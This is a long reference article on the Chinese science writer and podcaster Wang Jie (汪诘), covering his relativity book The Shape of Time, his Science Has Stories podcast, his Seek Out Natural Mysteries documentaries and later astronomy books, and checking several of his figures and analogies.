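# Wang Jie (汪诘): Chinese science writer, podcaster and founder of Science Sound

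## How Wang Jie came to science writing, and his first book

Wang Jie (汪诘) is a Chinese science writer and podcaster. He hosts the podcast Science Has Stories (科学有故事), founded the studio Science Sound (科学声音) and publishes on Bilibili, a large Chinese video platform. His first book, *The Shape of Time* (时间的形状, 2012), is a popular history of relativity. His later books cover astronomy, critical thinking and future technology.

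Wang's name is usually written 汪诘, but the book-review site Goodreads credits *The Shape of Time* to 汪洁. Both given-name characters are pronounced *jié*; 诘 means "to question closely" and 洁 means "clean". Most people type Chinese by sound, so a cataloguer could easily have picked the wrong character. Wang could also have changed the way he signs his books after 2012. The only way to tell which happened is to check the title page of the first edition. The astronaut Wang Jie (王杰) is a different person with a different family name, though the two men's names are spelled the same in Latin letters.

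Wang works in kepu (科普), the popularisation of science through books, talks, broadcasts and online video. Some practitioners are academicians, the members of China's two national academies. Organisers have called on each academician to take part in at least one public event a year, and Hu Minqi (胡珉琦, 2026), in *院士领衔科普潮*, reported nearly 10,000 events in under three years. One academician, Wang Pinxian, has almost 1.7 million followers on Bilibili. Others fit kepu around a profession or take it up afterwards. The gynaecologist Tan Xianjie (谭先杰, 2026), in *医学科普的“为”与“不为”*, reports more than ten books and over 300 talks alongside his hospital work in Beijing. Wu Yuren, a retired physics professor, makes short videos with a team whose accounts had close to 15 million followers by the end of 2024, according to Ren Mimi (任咪咪), in *吴於人*. A third group makes kepu its main occupation without having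 had a research career, and it accounts for much of what the public sees. Fang Linlin (房琳琳, 2023) wrote in Science and Technology Daily that very few people behind well-known accounts combine a research background with skill in multimedia writing. As far as the record shows, Wang belongs to this third group.

How Wang Jie came to science writing is poorly documented. No confirmed source gives his education or his occupation before 2012, and his author entry on Goodreads has no biography. The best evidence of his background is a few remarks in *The Shape of Time*, from long excerpts that a reader posted on Goodreads in January 2018. Wang admits that he doesn't really understand the spin of particles either, and tells readers they need not get to the bottom of it. In a passage on the Italian physicist Gabriele Veneziano, who found the beginnings of string theory while playing with a 200-year-old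 mathematical function, he counts himself among the majority who dislike numbers and so remain ordinary people. Near the end he regrets that he can only wait for physicists to finish their work, and he envies any student still young enough to join them. Another reader, writing in March 2015, recalled Wang saying that he had devoted himself to the book purely for the public good.

In these jokes at his own expense, Wang presents himself as an enthusiast outside physics. A man with a science degree could have made the same jokes, so they don't establish his education, but they do suggest how he saw his job. In *新媒体时代科学家参与科普的创作与传播策略*, a study of how scientists can take part in kepu, Gao Rong and Xu Jing (高荣, 许静, 2024) propose that scientists and professional creators divide the work between them. Scientists bring authority to this work. In his first book, Wang writes as a companion to the reader,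 someone who has found the subject hard and has come back to explain it.

### *The Shape of Time*

The book's Chinese subtitle, 相对论史话, means roughly "an informal history of relativity". According to the publisher's description, the first five of its ten chapters follow physics from Galileo and Newton to Einstein. The sixth is written like a novel and tells a true story spanning more than half a century. The publisher does not name the subject, saying only that many young people today can hardly believe it happened. The last four chapters cover four-dimensional spacetime, the large-scale picture of the universe, the interior of the atom and the search for a theory of everything, a single theory that would explain all the known forces and particles.

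*Shihua* (史话), the genre in the subtitle, had a following in Chinese popular physics well before 2012. According to the profile *李淼，一个有趣的另类科学家* (2017), the string theorist Li Miao began posting a "short history of string theory" online in 2001, mixing science with history and gossip. The same profile describes Chinese scientists of the time as mostly absorbed in research and seldom interested in popularizing science, which left room for other writers. Cao Tianyuan then wrote a history of quantum physics in the style of martial-arts fiction. In one scene, Einstein faces into the wind, hair flying, with Louis de Broglie and Erwin Schrödinger behind him, ready to die for classical theory. In *量子世界的说书人*, a review of the book, Tian Song (田松) observed that Cao combines old official language with lines from martial-arts films, and that readers need to know both to get the humor.

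Wang's book has the same tone. His publisher introduces Einstein as a wandering swordsman who belongs to no school and whose signature move is relativity. Wang sums up Einstein's view of the world as "one centre and two basic points". The centre is causality, and the two points are locality (nothing acts instantly at a distance) and realism (things have properties whether or not anyone looks). The phrase is a Communist Party slogan from the 1980s about economic development. Chinese adults recognise the joke at once, and it makes the three abstract terms easy to remember.

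Wang revised the book at least once. Goodreads dates its first publication to 2012, but the text that the reader copied in January 2018 mentions the first detection of gravitational waves, in September 2015, a figure for world energy consumption in 2015, and the quantum communication satellite that China launched on 16 August 2016. The revised text therefore dates from between August 2016 and January 2018. Some older passages seem to remain. The text gives the age of the universe as 13.7 billion years in a passage on the Big Bang and 13.8 billion in the closing pages. Cosmologists moved from the first figure to the second in 2013, so Wang probably updated only the later chapter.

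Whether *The Shape of Time* won the Wenjin Book Award, and in which year, is unconfirmed. The National Library of China has given the award every year since 2004 to books that combine careful research with accessible writing, according to Merton College's *Professor Dame Jessica Rawson has been awarded the 2026 Wenjin Book Award* (2026). Rawson received a "Nomination Award", so the prize has more than one grade, and a claim that a book "received the Wenjin" needs checking for the grade as well as the year. Neither the Goodreads entry nor the publisher's description there mentions a prize for Wang's book, though a description written for the first edition would predate any award.

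### The falling lift

Wang's way of explaining is easiest to see in the passage on why gravity bends light. He begins with a conversation in which Einstein tries out an idea on Haller, his superior at the patent office in Bern. Einstein tells Haller that acceleration and gravity are physically equivalent, which physicists call the equivalence principle. Someone doing experiments in a lift that accelerates upward through empty space, at the same rate as things fall on Earth, will get the same results as someone in a lift standing still on Earth. Haller asks about circular motion, and Einstein has him imagine sitting inside a hollow ball on a chain while someone whirls it round. Haller would feel pressed against the outer wall and could not tell this force from his own weight.

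Wang's Einstein mistakenly calls that pressing force centripetal, though this doesn't affect the argument. The centripetal force is the wall's inward push on the passenger; the outward pull the passenger seems to feel is the centrifugal force.

Wang then uses a thought experiment, an imagined situation that shows what a theory implies. Readers are asked to close their eyes and picture themselves in a lift in free fall, where everything floats. They take a glass marble from a pocket, let go of it and flick it, and it drifts away in a straight line at a steady speed. An observer on the ground, looking through the lift's transparent walls, sees the marble follow a parabola, because it keeps its sideways speed while falling with the lift.

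If free fall completely cancels gravity for the passenger, a flash of light, like the marble, must cross the lift in a straight line and hit the far wall at the height where it started. But the lift falls while the light crosses, so an observer on the ground sees the light follow a curve and land lower than it started.

Wang tells readers that people never see this because light travels so fast and bends so little. Light crosses a lift 3 metres wide in 10⁻⁸ seconds. An object falling from rest drops ½*gt*², where *g* is 9.8 metres per second squared and *t* is the time, so in 10⁻⁸ seconds it drops about 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ metres, less than a third of the width of a proton. A marble flicked at 1 metre per second takes 3 seconds to cross the lift and, by the same formula, falls 44 metres.

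The lift thought experiment proves that light bends, but it accounts for only part of the bending. Einstein used similar reasoning in 1911 to predict how far the Sun would deflect passing starlight. His finished theory of 1915 doubled that prediction, because mass also curves the space the light crosses. The eclipse measurements of 1919 favoured the larger value.

### Figures and analogies

One number in the copied text is wrong by a factor of about a thousand. In a passage on time travel, Wang cites an estimate by the American physicist Michio Kaku that all the energy the Sun gives off in a day would open a wormhole, a tunnel through spacetime, only a few nanometres wide. To illustrate this amount of energy, Wang puts the Sun's daily output at 10²⁸ kilowatt-hours and the world's consumption in 2015 at 10¹⁴, and concludes that one day's output would supply the world for 100 trillion years.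 The consumption figure is about right, but the solar figure is too high. The Sun radiates 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, which over 86,400 seconds comes to 3.3 × 10³¹ joules, or about 9 × 10²⁴ kilowatt-hours. That would last about 90 billion years.

The Sun's daily output is roughly 10²⁸ watt-hours, so a confusion of units would explain the figure. The Goodreads copy shows exponents as ordinary digits, so 10²⁸ looks like 1028, but it also gives the ratio in words, as 100 trillion, which rules out a lost or garbled exponent. Checking a printed edition is the only way to tell whether the mistake is Wang's own.

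Other sums are correct. A spacecraft travelling at one ten-thousandth of the speed of light would take 43,000 years to reach Proxima Centauri, the nearest star, using Wang's distance of 4.3 light years. If the universe's age were scaled down to a hundred years, the 3 million years since the first apes stood upright would take up a little less than eight days, as he writes.

He is less reliable when he uses an analogy to define something. He tells readers that in curved spacetime only light years, not kilometres, can measure the distance to a star, because a light year is really a unit of spacetime. But a light year is a fixed number of kilometres, about 9.5 trillion, so any difficulty in defining distance affects both units. To explain the Big Bang, he shrinks the early universe to the size of a prison cell. A prisoner who looks ahead sees his own back a few metres away, and if he runs forward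 he arrives where he started, because space curves round on itself and has no outside. This is a good picture of a space that is finite yet has no edge. Wang then adds that, although the question remains open, more and more cosmologists think today's universe is infinite, as though the cell had grown into an endless space. In the standard theory a finite space stays finite however long it expands, so the universe cannot fit both descriptions.

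Wang's explanation of Bell's inequality has a similar flaw. The inequality is a mathematical limit on how closely measurements of separated particles can agree if the particles carry fixed properties. Wang explains correlation through the film *The Truman Show*, whose hero notices that a yellow car always follows a woman with flowers. A perfect link like this scores 1, and no link scores 0. He then calculates the score by counting how often two measurements both come out positive, so that eight times in ten gives 0.8. By that count, two unrelated measurements would score about 0.25 instead of 0, because both would still be positive about a quarter of the time. Bell's own measure runs from −1 to +1 and avoids the problem. A reader of Wang's version would understand that the inequality compares rates of agreement, but could not use his definition to check the inequality.

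Wang is more accurate about the 2016 quantum communication satellite. Chinese newspapers had run excited front-page stories about quantum communication, and in one paragraph he correctly explains what the technology can and cannot do. The satellite is used for encryption, and the messages themselves still travel by ordinary optical means. It cannot stop anyone from eavesdropping, but it can reveal an eavesdropper at once, so the two sides can break off or change the key. It cannot send anything faster than light, and he calls the idea that it will one day teleport people nonsense (扯淡).

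### Readers

On Goodreads, 30 people have rated the book, with an average of 4.2 stars. Twenty-five gave it four or five stars, and eight wrote reviews. The reader who copied out the long passages had already read all the material in other books but found this one livelier, and recommended it to people who know nothing about relativity. Another reviewer understood several thought experiments for the first time. A third started the book after six in the evening and finished it at half past midnight.

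Three of the eight complain that Wang is long-winded. One, in October 2014, enjoyed the book anyway and came away understanding the whole theoretical framework. Another, in December 2017, could hardly wait to learn more. The third gave up after a few sections in May 2022, writing that Wang had avoided the dryness of science but brought in something duller, and that glib talk is no substitute for interest. The first complaint predates the revised text, so the long-windedness was there before the revision. The conversations, asides and film scenes probably explain both the complaints and the praise, since they slow down impatient readers but help beginners keep going. Thirty ratings on a mainly English-language site are too few to measure how readers in China received the book.

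## The podcast, the studio and the video channels

In 2011, before *The Shape of Time*, Wang Jie was running an English education firm. He says so in Sixth Tone's *The Truth is Out There*, a first-person account he gave to a journalist, probably in the second half of 2020, judging by the events it mentions. In his spare time, he wrote popular science articles and posted them on blogs and forums, and his growing popularity motivated him to continue. By 2017 he was earning enough from this work to leave his job and become a full-time author and podcaster.

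### Science Has Stories

Wang doesn't name his podcast in that account or say when it began, though he presumably means Science Has Stories. A podcast directory listed 751 episodes in November 2025. If the show was already running by the end of 2017, it has averaged at most about 95 episodes a year, or a little under two a week. Directories tend to count short announcements as episodes, so the number of full programmes is probably smaller.

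One of the full programmes is a 25-minute talk on Chinese scientific achievements. Its notes list dozens of research papers, grouped into chemistry and materials, astronomy and physics, and physiology and medicine. Even two dozen papers would leave only about a minute for each, enough to name a result and say why it matters but not to explain how the researchers got it.

A listener who hears a surprising claim can look up the paper to check that it exists, when it came out and which journal published it. For a talk on this subject, the authors' affiliations also show whether a Chinese laboratory led the work or was one of many partners. The abstract usually gives the main finding in a few sentences, and the journal's page should show any later correction or retraction.

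But Wang could list a paper and still misreport it, for example by presenting a result in mice as a treatment for people. Listeners could only find out by checking each claim against the paper, and few will do that for dozens of papers. The list also can't show whether he chose the papers well. A talk about one country's successes leaves out its failures and other countries' work on the same problems, so a listener could verify every paper and still not know how Chinese science compares with other countries' science.

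### The first documentary series

Wang had long wanted to see a Chinese science documentary as compelling as those of the BBC or National Geographic. He had hoped the state broadcaster, China Central Television, would make one, but found Chinese producers far more interested in history and the humanities. In 2019 he began making a ten-part series himself, *Seek Out Natural Mysteries* (寻秘自然). He was 41 and had no experience hosting documentaries. He told Sixth Tone that he put in "a few million yuan" of his own money.

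The series covers four puzzles: the origin of life, mass extinction, light curves (graphs of how a star's brightness changes over time) and ball lightning. Wang based many of the scripts on his earlier work, though he doesn't say whether that meant articles, books or podcast episodes. The pandemic delayed the start of filming by several months, to May 2020. The crew filmed in places including the Gobi Desert and the beaches of the South China Sea.

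Wang's audience made up for some of what the production lacked. In Qinghai province, the crew found a geology park full of wind-carved boulders that was ideal for a piece on how life began. The park turned them away because they had no filming permit, so Wang asked for help on social media. He had five replies within minutes, and the park let the crew in within an hour because a fan of the podcast knew a senior official at the local tourism bureau. Other people offered free rides and places to stay. Wang says that every scientist the team approached for an interview supported the idea, including those who were camera-shy.

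He released a trailer in July 2020, and later that year the series streamed free on nearly every Chinese platform. In many comments on the trailer, viewers said they were glad to have a science documentary narrated in Chinese, with no subtitles to read. Fans donated a few hundred to several thousand yuan each, but the total fell far short of the cost of the series.

Wang calls the production values amateur compared with the BBC's. He blames this partly on the budget, but more on a shortage of designers who understand a scientific concept well enough to draw it for a mass audience and of camera operators willing to track animal droppings in freezing weather.

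Wang is less careful about competing documentaries. He says that Chinese filmmakers had made none of the excellent science documentaries that followed Carl Sagan's *Cosmos* in the 1980s. But *影响世界的中国植物*, a Chinese documentary series about the country's plants and their influence on the world, came out in 2019, a year before his own. Wang might answer that he meant hard science rather than natural history, which would be a fair distinction but would make his claim much narrower.

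He thinks the gap exists because investors won't fund science documentaries when no Chinese one has made a profit, and none can make a profit without funding. He compares this with Chinese science fiction, which investors avoided until *The Wandering Earth* broke box-office records in 2019. On this view, his own series was as much a demonstration for investors as a programme for viewers. Because it was free, though, it could show that people would watch but not that they would pay.

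### Into the cinema

The Language Flagship's *May 13th and 14th "Secret Nature 2" screening in Beijing* summarizes a podcast episode of under eight minutes for learners of Chinese. In the episode, the speaker announces two screenings of a film whose title the summary translates as "In Search of Nature II". The summary names neither the speaker nor the podcast, but the title matches Wang's series and the speaker talks as the person responsible for the film, so this is very probably Wang. The summary also gives no year. The likeliest is 2023, the only year between 2021 and 2026 when 13 and 14 May both fell on a weekend.

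The film's licence allowed cinemas to show it, but cinema managers thought science films were hard to sell. The speaker therefore decided to buy out a cinema and sell the tickets himself, an arrangement in which the film-maker bears the loss on every empty seat. He planned two screenings, one showing two films and the other ending with an audience participation session. He wanted to learn whether people who had seen the film would recommend it, and he described each ticket as a step towards supporting Chinese science films.

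People who hear about a screening on a science podcast are already interested in science, and many of them would have bought a ticket out of loyalty. Cinema managers could therefore have learned little from a full house about demand among the general public. Recommendations were a better measure because they could bring in people who had never heard of the podcast.

By March 2026 Wang had directed a fifth film, *The Code of Life* (寻秘自然：生命密码), which had its national premiere at the Shanghai Science and Technology Museum. In *银幕亮起时，科学的种子悄然发芽*, a column in the newspaper 科普时报, Yin Chuanhong (尹传红, 2026) counts getting into cinemas among the goals Wang has already met, but gives no box-office figures or number of screens. In 2020 Wang planned to make a show a year for the next five years, and he has come close if the first series counts as one of the five works.

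### How *The Code of Life* works

Wang described the film's construction in an article printed beside Yin's column, *藏在“糖果工厂”的思考，科普电影可以这样做*. The film is about what life is, and it follows the history of the subject from Charles Darwin's greenhouse, which the crew rebuilt at full size, through Gregor Mendel's pea plants and the double helix to gene editing. Wang worried that serious material would put children off. He reasoned that a serious subject doesn't need a serious presentation, so he turned the inside of a cell into a brightly coloured sweet factory.

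In the factory, DNA is a ladder of fruit sweets stuck together. Helicase, the enzyme that separates the two strands so the cell can copy them, is a soft gummy sweet. The single-strand binding proteins, which coat the separated strands and stop them from rejoining, are chewing gum.

The chewing gum is a good analogy because stickiness is the property that matters. The ladder also works, since each rung of DNA is a pair of chemical units. The gummy sweet is weaker, because helicase is a tiny motor that uses chemical energy to force the strands apart, and a soft sweet doesn't suggest force. Wang also wants the molecules to seem alive, bustling tirelessly to keep life going. This will probably help children remember the names, but they may also conclude that the molecules know where to go, when in fact molecules jostle at random and bind to whatever fits them.

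Readers have more reasoning to do with the falling lift in *The Shape of Time*. If they accept the starting point, they can work out that light must bend. Viewers can't work out how a cell copies its DNA from a sweet factory, so they have to accept the film's explanation on trust. That may be reasonable for a young audience meeting these names for the first time.

A second strand deals with the Chinese scientists who in 1965 completed the synthesis of crystalline bovine insulin, a protein of 51 amino acids. Wang complains that in class this is only a passage of patriotic description. He wanted children to see the conditions the scientists worked in and how they learned from their failures, so that they would understand the reason for the pride in the textbook. His article doesn't mention that groups in the United States and West Germany were trying to synthesise insulin in the same years.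 Including this competition would help children see why the work was urgent.

The last strand is a short science-fiction drama about a couple who learn that their child may inherit a genetic disease. They can let the child develop naturally and risk the disease, or have the faulty gene repaired in the embryo and accept the unknown risks of editing. Then "gene hackers" tempt them with a child who is cleverer and stronger. Wang wants viewers to ask what their own parents would choose and what they would choose themselves. He gives no answer because he thinks a real predicament has more force than any amount of theory.

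Wang's account of the predicament, though, leaves out a third choice. Most couples who know they carry a disease caused by a single gene can have several embryos tested and implant one that is free of it, without any editing. This is the usual reply to the medical case for editing embryos, and viewers who don't know about it will think the parents have fewer options than they do. Testing doesn't remove the temptation to enhance the child, since it can only select among the genes the parents already have.

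### Money, the studio and the accounts

Yin writes that Wang spent 500,000 yuan of his own money on his first science video. That is much less than the few million Wang reported in 2020, but the two figures may cover different things. Ten episodes at 500,000 yuan each would cost 5 million, so Yin's figure could be the cost of a first episode or of an earlier trial. Both figures seem to come from Wang himself, and neither source includes accounts that could confirm them.

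Neither source mentions Wang's studio, Science Sound. In 2020 he spoke of "my crew" and of his own money, which would fit either a small company or a personal venture. The studio's founding date, legal form, staff and income are unconfirmed, including how much it earns from advertising, paid courses, books and sponsorship. It is also unconfirmed which Bilibili accounts belong to Wang and which to the studio. The first series went out on many platforms at once, so the follower count of any single account would understate his audience.

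Neither source reports a correction, a removal or a dispute over his broadcasts. One is Wang's own account and the other is by a columnist who has known him for more than ten years, so neither was likely to include complaints.

Wang set four goals for his films: to reach cinema quality, to get into cinemas, to reach audiences abroad and to build an industry that could fund itself. He told Yin that the last two were "still on the way" (还在路上). Yin thinks science films in general face this difficulty because they cost a lot, take a long time to make and bring uncertain returns, which often scares investors off. Wang had given much the same explanation in 2020, before he made the films, which were meant to change investors' minds.

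## Later books on astronomy, critical thinking and future technology

By 2024 Wang had published nine popular science books in China, according to the author note for *Eye Beyond the Sky*, the English translation of an astronomy book, on the website of the Norwegian bookseller Akademika. Records confirm three titles besides *The Shape of Time*.

| Book | Date | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| *Alien Defence Plan* (外星人防御计划) | December 2012 | The search for extraterrestrial civilisations |
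| *Prison of Time* | 2019 or earlier | Unconfirmed |
| *Eye Beyond the Sky* | September 2024, in English | Telescopes and space probes |

Goodreads credits *Alien Defence Plan* to 汪洁, the spelling it also uses for *The Shape of Time*. The author is very probably the same man, since both books came out in the same year and have subtitles describing them as informal histories. The second book under 汪洁 makes it slightly more likely that Wang used that spelling in 2012, but Goodreads could have misspelled his name once and then filed the other book under the same author entry.

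Akademika lists the original title of *Eye Beyond the Sky* in English, so the Chinese title and date are unconfirmed. Wang probably finished the book after late 2021, because it covers the James Webb telescope and a Chinese solar satellite, which were both launched then. If the nine books include this one and the other two in the table, five are still unidentified. Those five may include his books on scientific thinking and future technology, whose titles and dates are also unconfirmed.

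According to the author note, *Prison of Time* won the popular science book award at the 18th Hundred Flowers Literature Awards (separate from China's Hundred Flowers film awards) in 2019, and *The Shape of Time* was one of ten winners of the eighth Wenjin Book Award and the only popular science book among them. If that is right, the second book won the Wenjin prize and was not just nominated. The note's date of 2012 for the Wenjin award is more doubtful. A prize given every year since 2004 would have reached its eighth round in 2011, before the book existed, so either the count or the starting year is wrong, and 2012 may be the year of publication. Publishers write such notes to sell books, and neither prize has been confirmed from the organisers' lists of winners.

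### The search for other civilisations

*Alien Defence Plan* has three parts, followed by a work of fiction. In the first part, Wang recounts 150 years of searching for extraterrestrial civilisations. For about the first two-thirds of that period, before astronomers began listening for radio signals in 1960, people looked for signs of life on Mars through telescopes and proposed signalling to the planet with mirrors.

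The second part deals with the Fermi paradox, named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked in 1950 where everybody was. The Galaxy is about 100,000 light years across and more than 10 billion years old. A spacecraft travelling at one ten-thousandth of the speed of light, like Wang's in *The Shape of Time*, would cross it in a billion years, less than a tenth of its age. A civilisation that started early enough could have reached every part of the Galaxy by now, yet nobody has found a trace of an alien civilisation.

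Intelligent life may be extremely rare, or civilisations may destroy themselves before they can travel. They may also see no reason to make the journey, or prefer to hide. A single confirmed signal would show that other civilisations exist, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that they don't, because astronomers have searched a tiny share of the possible directions and frequencies. Wang tells readers that scientists are still debating the question.

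In the third part, he presents his own plan for defending the Earth against an alien invasion. He calls it "tossing out a brick to attract jade" (抛砖引玉), a Chinese idiom for offering a rough idea in the hope of drawing better ones from others. The plan would be needed only if some of the answers in the second part are wrong, such as that no other civilisations exist or that none of them travel. Any civilisation able to send a force between the stars would be far ahead of ours, so planning against its weapons, which nobody can describe, is mostly guesswork. Wang presents the plan as a way to stir readers' imaginations, which it can do even if it wouldn't work.

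The book closes with a science-fiction novella into which Wang tried to fit everything he had explained. He later ended *The Code of Life* with fiction too. The book has only one rating on Goodreads, four stars, and no reviews.

### Telescopes and space probes

*Eye Beyond the Sky* has 409 pages and 27 chapters, covering 13 ground-based observatories and 14 space missions. Its translator, Xiaoyan Huang, is also Wang's literary assistant and helps him review English-language sources. She therefore knew the material behind the book, although an outside translator might have been quicker to question a doubtful claim.

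Readers can read the chapters in any order, according to *Instruments astronomiques contemporains* (2025), a French-language review. Many chapters open with the press conference announcing a discovery. Wang then turns to the people involved and how they designed, built and used the instrument, and ends with its place in the history of astronomy. Each chapter has a substantial bibliography, which Springer also offers free on its website.

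Opening with the announcement shows readers why a machine matters, but it can make a discovery seem settled the day scientists present it. In March 2014, a team using the BICEP2 telescope at the South Pole announced signs of gravitational waves from the first moments of the universe. Within a year, further analysis showed that dust in our Galaxy could account for the signal. A writer who starts with a press conference also has to explain how other scientists assessed the result.

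Wang begins the book with Edwin Hubble at the Mount Wilson Observatory in California. The chapter title refers to a discovery that kept Albert Einstein up at night, which must be the expansion of the universe. Hubble worked out the distances to nearby galaxies using Cepheids, stars that brighten and fade regularly. Henrietta Leavitt had found that Cepheids with slower cycles give off more light. Astronomers can therefore work out a Cepheid's true brightness from its cycle, then compare it with its apparent brightness to find its distance. If one of two identical stars looks a hundred times fainter, it is ten times as far away.

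In 1929 Hubble compared the distances of 24 galaxies with their speeds. Vesto Slipher, at another observatory, had measured most of the speeds from the reddening of the galaxies' light. On average, a galaxy twice as far away was receding twice as fast. Observers anywhere in an evenly expanding universe would see this.

Einstein had added a term to his equations in 1917 to keep the universe still, and he gave it up in 1931, the year he visited Mount Wilson. Others still doubted that the universe was expanding. The astronomer Fritz Zwicky had suggested in 1929 that light loses energy as it travels, which would make distant galaxies look red even if they weren't moving. Astronomers could test the two explanations by measuring how quickly distant exploding stars fade. Expansion stretches out time as well as light, so these stars should appear to fade in slow motion, whereas they should fade at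 the usual speed if light only loses energy. In the 1990s, astronomers found that distant exploding stars do fade more slowly than nearby ones, by the amount that expansion predicts.

Wang rightly concludes from Hubble's story that "science speaks with evidence". But in the same sentence, which the French reviewer quotes, he traces humanity's understanding of the universe back to Hubble at Mount Wilson, which gives Hubble and his telescope too much credit. Hubble relied on Leavitt's work on variable stars and Slipher's measurements of galaxies' speeds, and the Belgian priest and physicist Georges Lemaître had derived the expansion of the universe from Einstein's equations two years earlier.

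He similarly credits the Chandra X-ray Observatory, launched in 1999, with being the first to reveal a violent universe of collisions and explosions. Astronomers detected X-rays from beyond the solar system in 1962, and several satellites mapped them before Chandra, though none made such sharp images. In both cases Wang exaggerates by treating an instrument's best work as the start of its field.

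Springer's description of the 27 instruments as the most important in human history is also hard to defend. Five of them are Chinese, including the solar satellite from 2021. The list leaves out Kepler, which found more than 2,600 planets around other stars. It includes Hipparcos, which measured the positions of about 118,000 stars precisely, but not its successor Gaia, which has measured nearly two billion. The selection makes more sense in a book for young Chinese readers, whom Wang encourages several times to take up science and who are more likely to work at an observatory in Guizhou or Hebei than on a NASA mission.

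The French reviewer calls the book a fascinating history, clearly laid out and well structured, and raises no objections. No review by an astronomer has been confirmed.

### Scientific thinking

According to the author note, Wang is secretary general of Voice of Science, a group of science writers, bloggers and scientists that aims to spread scientific knowledge and "scientific ways of thinking" to people of all ages. The name is evidently another translation of 科学声音, the Chinese name of Science Sound, though the group described in the note sounds more like an association than a production studio. In 2020, Wang told Sixth Tone that his own aims were to spread scientific knowledge and "the scientific spirit", and to seek truth wherever he could find it.

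These statements describe a purpose but don't define scientific thinking, and it is unconfirmed whether Wang teaches a fixed set of rules. He does cite sources, in the bibliographies of *Eye Beyond the Sky* and in the paper lists that accompany at least one podcast episode, and he treats evidence as what settles an argument.

The book's third chapter covers the Wow! signal, a good case for applying that standard. On 15 August 1977, the Big Ear radio telescope in Ohio picked up a strong narrowband signal, and the astronomer Jerry Ehman wrote "Wow!" beside it on the printout. The evidence supports no stronger claim than the one in Wang's chapter title, which calls it a *possible* signal from an alien civilisation.

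Big Ear relied on the Earth's rotation to sweep its view across the sky, so a fixed point took 72 seconds to cross it. The signal rose and fell over the same length of time, as expected of a source far beyond the Earth. But the telescope had two receivers that looked at the same spot about three minutes apart, and only one of them recorded anything. Later searches there found nothing. Some astronomers have proposed natural sources, such as a sudden brightening of a hydrogen cloud. With a single observation, nobody can rule out either a natural source or a transmitter, so someone who thinks scientifically can find the signal exciting and still decline to say what it was.

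In the last chapter, Wang observes that science has split into so many specialities that a researcher may spend a lifetime on one narrow area. Outside their own fields, scientists too have to judge claims they can't test for themselves. This is a good reason to teach such habits, though Wang doesn't draw that conclusion in the quoted passage.

### Predictions about Chinese astronomy

No book by Wang on future technology has a confirmed title, so it is unknown which technologies he covers or when he expects them to arrive. In his best-documented prediction, he writes that new Chinese instruments are gradually moving the centre of world astronomy from West to East. This appears in the chapter of *Eye Beyond the Sky* on LAMOST, a telescope north-east of Beijing that can record the spectra of up to 4,000 stars and galaxies at once.

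His best evidence comes from radio astronomy. The FAST telescope in Guizhou has a 500-metre dish, and no other single dish has come close to it in size since the Arecibo telescope in Puerto Rico collapsed in December 2020. The West is still well ahead in optical astronomy. The largest telescopes in Hawaii and Chile, which Wang also covers, have mirrors 8 to 10 metres wide, and China has none of that size. He doesn't say when the shift will happen or how to measure it, so almost any new Chinese telescope could count in favour of the prediction and nothing could clearly refute it.

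In the chapter on the Square Kilometre Array (SKA), a radio observatory under construction in South Africa and Australia, he goes further. He calls the Chinese team the creator of the project and the backbone of its science, and writes that it is opening a new era in astronomy. China was one of seven countries that signed the SKA's founding treaty in 2019, but astronomers from several countries began developing the idea in the early 1990s, and the headquarters are in Britain. The Chinese text may have said "one of the creators", a common phrase that a translator can easily shorten by accident.

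In March 2025, the Australian half of the observatory produced its first image, using less than 1 per cent of its planned antennas (1,024 of 131,072).
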